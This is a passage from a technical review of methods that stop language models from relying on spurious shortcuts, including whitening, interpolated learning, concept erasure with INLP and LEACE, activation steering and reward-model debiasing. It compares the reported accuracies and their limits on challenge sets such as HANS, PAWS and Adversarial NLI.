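Whitening also changes the order in which a model learns. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, show this for a linear model with squared error and more examples than dimensions. The model's final predictions are the same with or without whitening, but without it, training fits high-variance directions first. If training starts from zero, the share of the final weight learned by time t along an axis with variance σ² is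 1 − exp(−σ²t). At t = 1, the ten examples give 80% on the axis where the features agree and 33% on the other, so the shortcut temporarily has about 0.4 times the weight of the intended feature. With whitening, the model learns along both axes at the same rate, so the shortcut gets no weight at any point. Gao and colleagues fine-tune for only five passes over the data, so the order of learning could matter in their experiments.

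### Tests of equal variance on its own

Holstege and colleagues tested rescaling without dropping any axes. They fine-tuned a network in the usual way, extracted its last-layer vectors, whitened them, and trained a new linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also improved on CelebA. For BERT on MNLI, with negation as the shortcut, the change was not statistically significant.

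Whitening made the MNLI classifier rely on directions with much lower variance, as intended, but didn't make it more robust. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need it for the task. Their result is evidence against rescaling as a general fix for shortcuts in language data. But it doesn't rule out that whitening could help with other shortcuts, such as word overlap, or when applied while BERT is still learning.

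A stronger penalty can also increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports a range of penalties in which this happens while the ordinary test error falls. Someone who tunes the penalty on in-distribution data could therefore increase reliance on the shortcut without noticing.

Whitening can reduce ordinary accuracy too. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, whitened frozen sentence vectors from eight models and trained classifiers on seven datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations. Average accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, a larger language model.

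Wadia and colleagues offer a likely reason for the largest losses. If there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes all training vectors equally long and perpendicular to each other, which erases information about which examples are similar. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8% on a dataset of 3,777 examples. MNLI has about 500 training pairs for each of BERT's dimensions, so the risk there is much smaller.

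Mickus and Attieh (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*. Training a linear classifier pulls examples with the same label together, while isotropy spreads points out evenly. When they optimised sentence and word vectors for four classification tasks, the vectors became more clustered and less isotropic in every case. They conclude that a set of points can't be isotropic and have well-defined clusters at once.

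That conclusion is too strong if isotropy only means equal variance and no correlation, because the whitened examples above meet both conditions and still form four perfect clusters. But if all MNLI examples with the same label shared a single point, the three points would lie in a plane, so 64 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance must include some variation that the labels don't explain.

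### Which parts of Kernel-Whitening the comparisons separate

Gao and colleagues report gains on challenge sets, but rescaling, dropping axes, the nonlinear kernel and the example weights could each explain them. Their main comparison includes BERT-whitening and Kernel-Whitening, each tested at 64 and at 384 dimensions.

BERT-whitening is only a linear transformation, but it comes within half a point of Kernel-Whitening on HANS at both 64 and 384 dimensions. The kernel and the weights therefore add little on HANS once the vectors are whitened and shortened, though the comparison changes both at once, so their separate contributions are unknown. The exact number of dimensions doesn't seem to matter much for HANS, since 64 and 384 give similar accuracy. But both settings drop at least half of BERT's dimensions, so the results don't separate the effect of dropping axes from the effect of rescaling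 the ones that remain.

Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested example weights separately in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*. Several researchers worked on both papers. Their method, DePro, measures nonlinear dependence between BERT's features using random cosine functions, then chooses example weights that reduce it. The weights must be non-negative and sum to the number of examples, since otherwise setting them all to zero would eliminate the measured dependence. The classifier still receives BERT's original vector.

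A second part of DePro makes the sentence vector retain more information about influential words. Without this part, DePro's accuracy was 68.7% on HANS, compared with 61.1% for standard fine-tuning, and 82.6% on MNLI, compared with 84.3%. Example weights can therefore produce a large gain on HANS without whitening. BERT-whitening achieves a similar gain without weights, but the gains apparently aren't additive when Kernel-Whitening combines the two methods.

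Three more runs would settle most of this: whitening with all 768 dimensions, dropping axes without rescaling the rest, and Kernel-Whitening with equal weights for all examples.

### Interpolated Learning

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, propose InterpoLL, which mixes the representations of different examples. They call an example a minority example if the shortcuts common in its class don't work for it, as with an entailment that has little word overlap. They call all other examples majority examples.

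To find minority examples without bias labels, they train TinyBERT on the task and treat every training example that it gets wrong as a minority example. They then train the main model. Whenever a majority example i comes up, they pick a random minority example j with the same label and replace the representation of i with

(1 − λ)zᵢ + λzⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The label stays the same, and minority examples keep their own representations. The mixing takes place only in training.

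In the ten-example dataset, mixing (1, 1) with (1, −1) gives (1, 1 − 2λ). The intended coordinate is unchanged, and the shortcut coordinate falls from 1 to an average of 0.5. Across all ten examples, the average product of shortcut and label falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If λ could range up to 1, this average would fall to −0.2, and the shortcut would be negatively associated with the label. Korakakis and colleagues found that this wider range gave clearly worse accuracy.

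TinyBERT's errors included about 95% of the known minority examples in MNLI, but this figure doesn't measure how many of its other errors were simply difficult examples. The TinyBERT that Sanh and colleagues trained was wrong on about a third of MNLI, so the minority set is probably much larger than the set of pairs where a known shortcut fails. The minority examples may not need to be identified precisely, though, since replacing TinyBERT with BERT-large, or using the main model's own errors after two passes over the data, changed accuracy on HANS by less than one point.

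The next table gives accuracy in percent for BERT. The first three rows are challenge sets. The next two cover minority examples among abusive tweets (FDCL18) and online comments (CivilComments). The last row gives accuracy on Amazon reviews for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, which measures how well the model works for the users it serves worst.

| Test | Standard fine-tuning | Best of nine other methods | InterpoLL |
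|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 62.4 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.9 | 64.1 | 68.7 |
| PAWS | 33.8 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| FDCL18 | 35.6 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| CivilComments | 63.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 53.8 | 53.4 | 55.2 |

In-distribution accuracy on MNLI, FEVER and QQP fell by no more than 0.6 points. Accuracy on PAWS showed a large gain, to 56.9%, but a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would get roughly 70%.

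Korakakis and colleagues also tested InterpoLL on eight larger models: four encoders like BERT, two encoder-decoder models (T5), and two decoder-only models (GPT-2). It improved average accuracy on five out-of-distribution tests by 5.4 to 6.7 points. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on BERT's architecture, although the largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

Part of InterpoLL's gain comes from mixing examples in general. An older method called mixup blends random pairs of examples and their labels, without identifying minority examples. It reached 69.3% on HANS, an improvement over standard fine-tuning about half as large as InterpoLL's. The direction of mixing also matters, since adding majority features to minority examples gave lower accuracy on HANS than InterpoLL, which does the reverse.

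For a clearer test, Korakakis and colleagues created an artificial shortcut by putting a label in front of each MNLI hypothesis. In training, this label was correct with probability p and random otherwise. In the test data, it was always random. With a strong shortcut (p = 0.8), InterpoLL scored 72.9% and standard fine-tuning scored 55.9%. With a weak one (p = 0.2), both scored about 80%.

InterpoLL's test with wrong labels is much less convincing. After 5% of the training labels were changed, standard fine-tuning fell from 84.9% to 41.8% on MNLI and to 38.1% on HANS, where a constant answer would score 50%. So little noise shouldn't normally do so much damage, so InterpoLL's large advantage in this test may reflect a problem with the baseline.

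### Discarding, rescaling and mixing

In the ten examples, subspace recovery with plain distances discards the direction where the two features disagree, whereas whitening stretches it.

| Approach | What happens to the ten examples | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace recovery with one direction | Counter-biased examples move to zero | Shortcuts are rare or varied enough to fall outside the subspace |
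| Whitening with all dimensions | Counter-biased examples move away from the centre | The shortcut benefits from high variance, and the intended feature is reliable |
| InterpoLL | Biased examples move towards counter-biased ones with the same label | A weak model's errors are mostly examples where the shortcut fails |

Whitening and InterpoLL keep the direction that a classifier needs to tell the two features apart. This makes them safer than subspace recovery when a shortcut is very common, as word overlap is in QQP. InterpoLL and the example weights in Kernel-Whitening also weaken the link between shortcut and label in the training data, which whitening alone can't do, but they need some counter-biased or bias-free examples to do it.

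## Finding shortcut directions without labels and erasing them

Unlike RISK, whitening and InterpoLL, some methods first locate a shortcut's direction in the representation and then remove it from every vector. Removing a known direction takes a single projection. Finding it is harder, because that requires information that separates the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails. Without bias labels, this information can come from the way examples scatter, from another model, or from a researcher's description of the shortcut.

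### Examples that lie near the wrong class

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the way samples scatter in the representation. They assume that a model becomes biased only when the shortcut is a stronger feature than the intended one. Suppose most circles in a set of pictures are red and most stars are purple. If colour dominates the representation, a purple circle lies closer to the average star than to the average circle, so it can be identified as an exception.

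Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), starts from a model after standard fine-tuning and keeps everything except the output layer frozen. It needs the task's labels but no bias labels, and has four steps:

1. Identification: compute the average vector of each class. Examples closer to another class's average than to their own form the minority group of their class, and the rest form the majority group.
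2. Neutralisation: average the two groups separately and take the midpoint. This estimates where the class would be centred if the shortcut had no relation to the label.
3. Elimination: learn a transformation t(z) = w(z − b) + b that pulls every example towards the midpoint of its class. Each coordinate has its own factor in w and its own offset in b.
4. Classifier update: train a new classifier on the transformed vectors, drawing equally from both groups. Minority examples that are still closer to another class after step 3 are left out.

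In the ten examples from the previous sections, the class with label +1 has its average at (1, 0.6). A counter-biased example at (1, −1) is 1.6 away from that average and 2.04 away from the other class's average at (−1, −0.6). It is still closer to its own class's average, so NSF finds no minority group. If we double the shortcut coordinate, the example moves to (1, −2) and the averages move to (1, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2). The distances are now 3.2 and 2.15, so the example is closer to the other class's average and NSF identifies it as part of a minority group. The midpoint between the groups at (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), where the shortcut coordinate is zero.

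Li and colleagues prove when this works for data of this kind with added noise. Let the shortcut coordinate be B times as large as the intended one and match the label with probability ρ. The two groups are then exactly right if

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1.

With ρ = 0.8, B must exceed 1.29. A shortcut no larger than the intended feature is always missed. NSF is therefore best suited to common, dominant shortcuts, which a small subspace is most likely to keep. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for weaker ones.

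The proof also assumes that the intended feature is perfectly reliable and that the noise is unrelated to the label. In real data, an example can lie near the wrong class because it is difficult or mislabeled. The minority group is the set of examples that a nearest-average classifier gets wrong, so NSF shares the main weakness of methods that rely on a weak model's errors.

The transformation in step 3 scales each coordinate separately, so it can remove a shortcut without damaging other features only if those features use different coordinates. If we rotated the ten examples by 45 degrees, both features would use both coordinates, and no pair of scaling factors could remove one feature and keep the other.

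The next table gives accuracy in percent. The shortcut in MNLI is negation.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard fine-tuning | Worst group, NSF | Average, standard fine-tuning | Average, NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 68.1 | 73.1 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| CivilComments (text) | 57.1 | 79.5 | 92.3 | 87.2 |
| Waterbirds (images) | 72.6 | 91.1 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| CelebA (images) | 47.2 | 84.3 | 95.6 | 88.7 |

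Worst-group accuracy rose by about 21 points on average, but by only 5 on MNLI. An earlier reweighting method, AFR, did slightly better on MNLI, at 73.4%. The CivilComments result is nine points higher than the roughly 70% reached by two methods that use bias labels. This is surprising because Li and colleagues describe such methods as an upper bound. The comparison may not be like for like, for instance if the papers define the groups differently.

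On Waterbirds, sampling equally from both groups, without any transformation, raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.9%. Adding the transformation that removes the shortcut raised it to 91.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing which examples were exceptions to the shortcut, although this may not hold for text.

### CURE and shortcuts that are topics

A shortcut can also be a topic. If most restaurant reviews about food are positive, a classifier may label a complaint about soggy breading and dry meat as positive. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to separate this topic information, which they call "concepts", from the rest of a review's content.

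CURE takes the vector x that a frozen language model computes for a review and trains several small networks on top:

1. A concept classifier learns to predict the review's topic from x.
2. A content extractor turns x into a new vector from which the concept classifier should find every topic equally likely. A "reversal network" tries to rebuild x from the new vector, so that the extractor doesn't discard everything else.
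3. A debiasing network processes both x and the extractor's output, and training pushes its two results towards the same direction. A margin sets how close they have to be.
4. The task classifier learns to predict the sentiment from the debiasing network's version of x.

The goals of the second step conflict. If the reversal network could rebuild x perfectly, the topic would be as easy to recover from the rebuilt vector as from x itself. Kocak and colleagues conclude that the goals are compatible because both losses level off during training. But the extractor is trained against only one fixed concept classifier, so it could be storing the topic in a form that this classifier can't detect. Training a new classifier on the extractor's output would be a better test.

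The reversal network is necessary, however. Without it, RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 91.5% to 79.75%, below the 89.25% of ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy in percent for three language models.

| Model | IMDB, fine-tuning | IMDB, CURE | Yelp, fine-tuning | Yelp, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.67 | 84.00 | 89.75 | 92.00 |
| MPNet | 79.33 | 81.50 | 89.00 | 90.75 |
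| RoBERTa | 78.83 | 83.50 | 89.25 | 91.50 |

Kocak and colleagues' headline figure is a 10-point gain on IMDB film reviews in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Only RoBERTa gained that much, while F1 rose by 2.2 points for DistilBERT and 1.0 for MPNet. All the Yelp accuracies are multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with a test set of 400 reviews. If so, a two-point gain means eight more reviews classified correctly. CURE improves accuracy in all six combinations, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But it also improves in-distribution accuracy in all six, by 0.5 to 2.25 points. Removing a useful shortcut should normally lower in-distribution accuracy, so the added layers may account for part of the gain.

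CURE uses GPT-4o to name the main topic of each review in one word and merge the answers into a shorter list. These topics are bias labels for the whole training set, and the concept classifier requires them. Kocak and colleagues call CURE unsupervised, but it is so only in the sense that people don't annotate the reviews. In a small check, seven people rated the accuracy of ten GPT-4o labels per dataset on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.3 for Yelp and 3.8 for IMDB.

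The same labels also determine the data split. The training set contains reviews on the topics most strongly related to sentiment, and the out-of-distribution test set contains reviews on the topics least related to it. The experiment therefore tests CURE on a shortcut that the researchers had already specified as a topic, and the test topics are largely neutral rather than misleading.

### Nullspace projection and LEACE

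With a label for the shortcut on each training example, we can remove it with linear algebra alone. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), mainly to remove information about gender. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the subspace at right angles to its weight vectors. The classifier then gives every example the same scores.
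3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

INLP combines all its rounds into a single projection matrix. Each round removes at least one direction, so the number of lost dimensions grows with every round. Belrose and colleagues (2023) compared INLP with their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), on removing a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's representations. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

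LEACE needs no rounds because Belrose and colleagues found an exact condition for success. No linear classifier can improve on a constant prediction if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the attribute. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the attribute and each coordinate. Among all linear maps (plus a constant) that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance:

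r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean vector, W whitens the data and W⁺ undoes the whitening. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute. LEACE whitens the vectors, finds the part related to the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

### What the linear guarantee covers

We can apply both methods to the ten examples, using the sign of the shortcut coordinate as the attribute. INLP's first classifier uses the vertical axis, and projecting that axis out leaves every example at (1, 0) or (−1, 0). But the intended coordinate agrees with the shortcut in eight of the ten examples, so the next classifier can still use it to predict the attribute. The second projection removes the horizontal axis too, which leaves every example at zero.

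LEACE does better. The intended coordinate has a covariance of 0.6 with the attribute, and the shortcut coordinate has a covariance of 1. LEACE sets the shortcut coordinate to zero and subtracts 0.6 times its old value from the intended coordinate. The biased example (1, 1) moves to (0.4, 0), and the counter-biased example (1, −1) moves to (1.6, 0). Their negatives move to (−0.4, 0) and (−1.6, 0). The five examples with a positive shortcut now average zero, as do the five with a negative one. The sign of the remaining coordinate still gives the correct label for all ten.

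That sign also matches the shortcut in eight cases out of ten, so a linear rule can recover the shortcut with 80% accuracy even after LEACE. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to convex losses such as cross-entropy but not to accuracy. The rule is right eight times by a small margin and wrong twice by a large one, so its loss is no better than that of a constant prediction, and a classifier trained in the usual way would learn nothing about the shortcut.

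The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from which a classifier can't predict gender overall but still can among the nurses, so they train each round's classifier on the examples of one randomly chosen class. In the ten examples, this version stops after removing the vertical axis, because all the remaining points with the same label then coincide.

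| Method | Biased example (1, 1) | Counter-biased example (1, −1) | Can a trained linear probe find the shortcut in the whole dataset? | Within one label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP on all examples | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No | No |
| LEACE | (0.4, 0) | (1.6, 0) | No | Yes |
| INLP within one label at a time | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | No |

None of the three keeps the label and hides the shortcut in both senses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can if the attribute is related to a two-way label. If the shortcut is hidden within each label, examples with label +1 have the average representation m₊ whatever their shortcut value, and those with label −1 have the average m₋. In our data, 80% of the examples with a positive shortcut have label +1, compared with 20% of those with a negative one. The averages for positive and negative shortcuts are therefore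 0.8m₊ + 0.2m₋ and 0.2m₊ + 0.8m₋, which differ by 0.6(m₊ − m₋). Hiding the shortcut in the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, but then m₊ equals m₋ and a linear classifier can't learn the label either.

A shortcut is by definition related to the label in the training data, so this conflict always arises in debiasing. It seems better to hide the shortcut among examples with the same label. Any remaining link between the vectors and the shortcut then comes only from the label, which we want the model to predict. TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE by He and colleagues, does this by making the averages equal within each label. They tested it only on images. After ordinary LEACE, attributes remained detectable within labels in all four image models they tried on photographs of faces.

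Belrose and colleagues found a similar problem in text. They used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Information about gender within each profession could explain this, since LEACE does not prevent a new classifier from using it.

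Retraining also makes the choice of erasure method less important. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if we retrain a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. LEACE's minimal change to the vectors therefore helps only when the classifier stays fixed or training includes such a penalty. For those cases, they propose SPLICE, which removes the same directions as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task's label.

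The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with 35 rounds of INLP, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. This matters less if a linear output layer comes directly after the erased vector, as in BERT, but a great deal if more layers follow.

### Labels from rules and programs

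INLP and LEACE both need the attribute's value for every training example, so they can't remove an unknown shortcut on their own. In the LEACE experiments on large language models, a part-of-speech tagger supplied these values. For shortcuts, the rules that UNMASK discovers can supply them.

Ravuru and Srivastava use the rules this way to retrain only the output layer. For each rule that the model relies on, they divide the examples by label and by whether the rule applies, then sample equally from each group. On CivilComments, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as an earlier result that used human annotations of demographic groups. Labels from rules can be as useful as human ones, at least for shortcuts that a program can detect in the text.

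NSF's groups could also supply the labels. In the example with the doubled shortcut, the difference between the majority and minority averages is (1, 2) − (1, −2) = (0, 4), which is the shortcut's direction. Unlike NSF's scaling, projecting out this direction would work even if it were spread over many coordinates. The groups would still have to be right, because an error in the labels would make the projection remove the wrong direction.

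### Shifting activations in generative models

A generative model has no single vector to clean before the final decision, since every layer adds to the representation. One option is to intervene in many places while the model runs. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, do this for a shortcut in multiple-choice questions, the preference for an option in a certain position. Their method, SteerFair, has five steps:

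1. List the possible rules, such as "always choose the first option".
2. Apply each rule to unlabelled questions. For "Is Yosemite in California? Answer yes or no", the first-option rule gives "yes". If the question ends with "no or yes", it gives "no".
3. Run the model on the questions with these answers attached and record the output of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different words.
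4. For each rule and head, find the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most. Make the directions for different rules perpendicular and average them.
5. When the model answers new questions, subtract a multiple of this average in selected heads, then restore the vectors' original length.

SteerFair doesn't use the correct answers at any step, but researchers have to describe the shortcut completely. Adila and colleagues leave extending the method to biases that can't be listed for future work.

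The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of three models that answer questions about images. The average is taken across different orders of the options, and the standard deviation between orders is in percentage points. In VGR, the models judge whether a caption describes a picture correctly.

| Test and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
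| ScienceQA, LLaVA | 64.3 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| ScienceQA, IDEFICS | 59.0 | 58.7 | 18.1 | 15.2 |
| ScienceQA, InstructBLIP | 56.3 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 9.2 |
| VGR, LLaVA | 71.0 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| VGR, IDEFICS | 52.6 | 52.1 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| VGR, InstructBLIP | 51.4 | 50.3 | 24.2 | 0.6 |

SteerFair makes the models more consistent but hardly more accurate. Adila and colleagues report an advantage of 10.86 accuracy points over a method trained with 100 labelled examples, but this figure matches the average difference in spread, while the average difference in accuracy is about 2 points. Consistency isn't enough, because a model can be consistently inaccurate. InstructBLIP's accuracy on VGR no longer depends on the order but is about the same as guessing.

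The fourth step may be a weak point. The direction along which examples of one rule vary most may not reflect what the rule has in common across questions. The variation might come from the subject of the question, for instance. Applying a direction to other data can also lower performance. When the researchers applied one from VGR to InstructBLIP on a third benchmark, MME, the model's score fell from 1,176 to 844.

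To find a direction, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, instead give a language model the same problem twice, once with advice to trust a mental shortcut, such as paying more attention to options at the top of a list, and once with advice to distrust it. The average difference between the model's internal vectors in the two cases gives the direction, which they subtract when the model runs. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in two models with over 70 billion parameters.

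The side effects on other benchmarks varied by model. Llama kept nearly all of its ability, while Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted biases in judgement. The directions in different models were almost unrelated, so each model needs its own. The two kinds of advice also differ in wording, so part of each direction may represent the instruction rather than the bias.

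### Reward models

Recent work applies the same ideas to reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it towards the answers people prefer. Reward models also use shortcuts, such as favouring long or neatly formatted responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) takes five known shortcuts, finds the individual neurons that correlate most with each, and replaces those neurons' values with their medians. The medians don't depend on the current response, so this removes everything the neurons encoded about it, including anything useful.

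*SteerRM* (2026) tries to avoid that damage with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The method compares paired responses that differ in style, finds the features that respond strongly and consistently to style, and suppresses them. Across six reward models, accuracy on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark rose by an average of 7.3 points. The features related to formatting were mostly in the early layers and carried over between models, unlike the directions in *CogBias*. But someone still has to decide that style is the shortcut and supply pairs that isolate it.

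Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, aim to avoid that decision. They assume that hidden spurious and non-spurious variables generate each text. They prove that the non-spurious ones can be identified even without a proxy for the spurious ones, and they train a reward model on estimates of the non-spurious variables. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' proof that inputs and labels alone can't reveal which features are intended, because Ng and colleagues also make assumptions about how the data arise, which rule out some of the competing explanations. Their guarantee therefore depends on how well those assumptions match real preference data.

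## Accuracy outside the training distribution

Challenge sets test the assumptions behind these methods. The table below shows accuracy in percent for RISK, from *Less is Better*, and for whitening, from Gao and colleagues. Every model is the usual BERT. FEVER-Symmetric refers to the first version, which has 717 pairs.

| Model | Reported in | Runs | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
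|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | *Less is Better* | 5 | 84.5 | 61.2 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| RISK | *Less is Better* | 5 | 84.5 | 71.3 | 88.3 | 63.9 | 90.1 | 56.5 |
| RISK without reconstruction loss | *Less is Better* | 5 | 84.2 | 69.2 | 87.6 | 60.1 | 90.5 | 50.6 |
| RISK without projection loss | *Less is Better* | 5 | 83.9 | 64.6 | 86.5 | 57.7 | 90.4 | 42.1 |
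| Standard fine-tuning | Gao and colleagues | From earlier work | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 91.0 | about 37 |
| BERT-whitening, 384 dimensions | Gao and colleagues | 4 | 83.7 | 70.4 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 87.3 | about 52 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 64 dimensions | Gao and colleagues | 4 | 84.4 | 70.1 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 90.8 | about 51 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 384 dimensions | Gao and colleagues | 4 | 83.9 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 87.6 | about 52 |

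RISK beats standard fine-tuning by 10.1 points on HANS, 8.8 on FEVER-Symmetric and 20.4 on PAWS. In-distribution accuracy is unchanged on MNLI and falls by 0.7 points on QQP. It rises by 2.7 points on FEVER, so the extra layers may account for part of RISK's benefit, as they may for CURE's.

The projection loss accounts for about two thirds of the gain on HANS and about 70% on the other two challenge sets. The narrow autoencoder without it adds only 3 to 6 points. This is decent evidence that the projection loss helps, even on QQP, where the geometric reason to expect a benefit is weakest. But it doesn't show that the loss works by removing shortcut features. A penalty that pulls BERT's vectors towards a few directions also restricts how far fine-tuning can change them, which could help on its own. Training RISK with squared distances would be a good way to check, since Wu and Gui's argument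 depends on using unsquared ones.

RISK's lead over other debiasing methods is much smaller than its lead over BERT. In Wu and Gui's comparison, the closest rival on HANS is the method of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, which scores 70.4%. It fine-tunes BERT a second time on examples that a weak model never learned or learned and then forgot. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) got 73.8% with a version whose weak model only averages word vectors, although accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.5 points. On FEVER-Symmetric, Gao and colleagues list a score of 65.9%, 2 points above RISK, for MoCaD, which corrects the bias-only model's confidence before using it. Wu and Gui left MoCaD out of their comparison. However, FEVER-Symmetric has 717 pairs, so the standard error of each score is almost 2 points.

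RISK and the product of experts both score 56.5% on PAWS, but the product of experts loses 3.9 points on QQP, so RISK's clearest advantage is that it keeps in-distribution accuracy. The results on HANS are similar: Wu and Gui report that the two methods do about equally well on the non-entailments, yet RISK scores 5 points higher overall. Entailments make up the other half of HANS, so RISK must score about 10 points higher on them.

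### PAWS and the answer "not a paraphrase"

If 31.3% of the evaluation pairs are paraphrases, as in PAWS as a whole, a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score 68.7%, 12 points more than RISK.

RISK's gain on PAWS could come entirely from answering "paraphrase" less often. Suppose a program ignores the questions and answers "not a paraphrase" with probability p. Its expected accuracy is

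0.313(1 − p) + 0.687p = 0.313 + 0.374p.

With p = 0.13, the program scores about 36%, like BERT. With p = 0.67, it scores about 56%, like RISK.

Gao and colleagues report accuracy on each class for several methods. The overall figures below are estimates based on the 31.3% share. A program that ignores the questions always scores 50% in the last column.

| Method | Paraphrases | Other pairs | Overall (estimated) | Mean of the two classes |
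|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 96.9 | 9.8 | 37 | 53 |
| Example reweighting | 49.7 | 51.2 | 51 | 50 |
| Product of experts | 50.3 | 61.2 | 58 | 56 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 64 dimensions | 91.2 | 32.4 | 51 | 62 |
| Kernel-Whitening, 384 dimensions | 72.7 | 43.2 | 52 | 58 |
| Always "not a paraphrase" | 0 | 100 | 69 | 50 |

Example reweighting seems to improve on BERT by about 14 points, but its answers are no better than chance. The product of experts has the highest overall accuracy of the trained models, but Kernel-Whitening with 64 dimensions distinguishes the classes better and loses almost no accuracy on QQP. This is some of the best evidence for modifying the representation, although 62% is still weak. Wu and Gui report only overall accuracy for RISK, so its 56.5% could reflect a real improvement or just a different mix of answers.

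Another useful measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how a model ranks the pairs, not on the threshold it uses to separate the two answers. Ranking at random would give about 31 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues report 35.1 for BERT trained on QQP, so changing the threshold would hardly have helped. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised the area to 83.1. Anyone with a debiased model's probabilities can compute this measure without further training.

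### Adversarial NLI

Wu and Gui also tested their MNLI models on the dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). Crowd workers were given a passage and a label, and tried to write a matching hypothesis that would fool a model. They saw the model's prediction and could try again if the model was right. Other workers then checked the pairs the model had got wrong, and the test set includes only verified errors. The data was collected in three rounds, each with a stronger model.

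| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BERT-base" in *Less is Better* | 0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Product of experts | 25.2 | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| RISK | 25.1 | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| Always the same answer | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The baseline scores zero because of how the test was made, so the zero is not evidence of a complete failure that RISK partly repairs. In round 1, workers attacked a BERT-Large model trained on MNLI and SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions. The round 1 test contains only pairs that this model got wrong, so the model scores zero by design. Nie and colleagues report 0, 28.9 and 28.8 for it, exactly the figures that Wu and Gui give for "BERT-base". Wu and Gui apparently copied the scores of a larger model with different training data.

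Any other model would probably score above zero in round 1, with or without debiasing. The product of experts is a fairer comparison, and RISK scores clearly higher than it only in round 2. Ravuru and Srivastava got similar scores of about 23%, 28% and 30% from BERT with a product of experts.

All these scores are below the 33.3% that a constant answer would get. Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers found weaknesses common to a whole class of models, not just the one they attacked. RISK apparently shares many of them. Adding the training data from all three rounds raised BERT-Large to 57.2%, 49.0% and 46.1%, so a model of this type can do better than a constant answer on these pairs.

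Wu and Gui also tested the models on text altered by TextFooler, a program that replaces words with similar ones until a model changes its answer. RISK scored 57.1%, the product of experts 53.8%, and BERT 33.0%. However, the replacements were selected to change BERT's answers, which again puts this baseline at a disadvantage.

### Choosing settings on a challenge set

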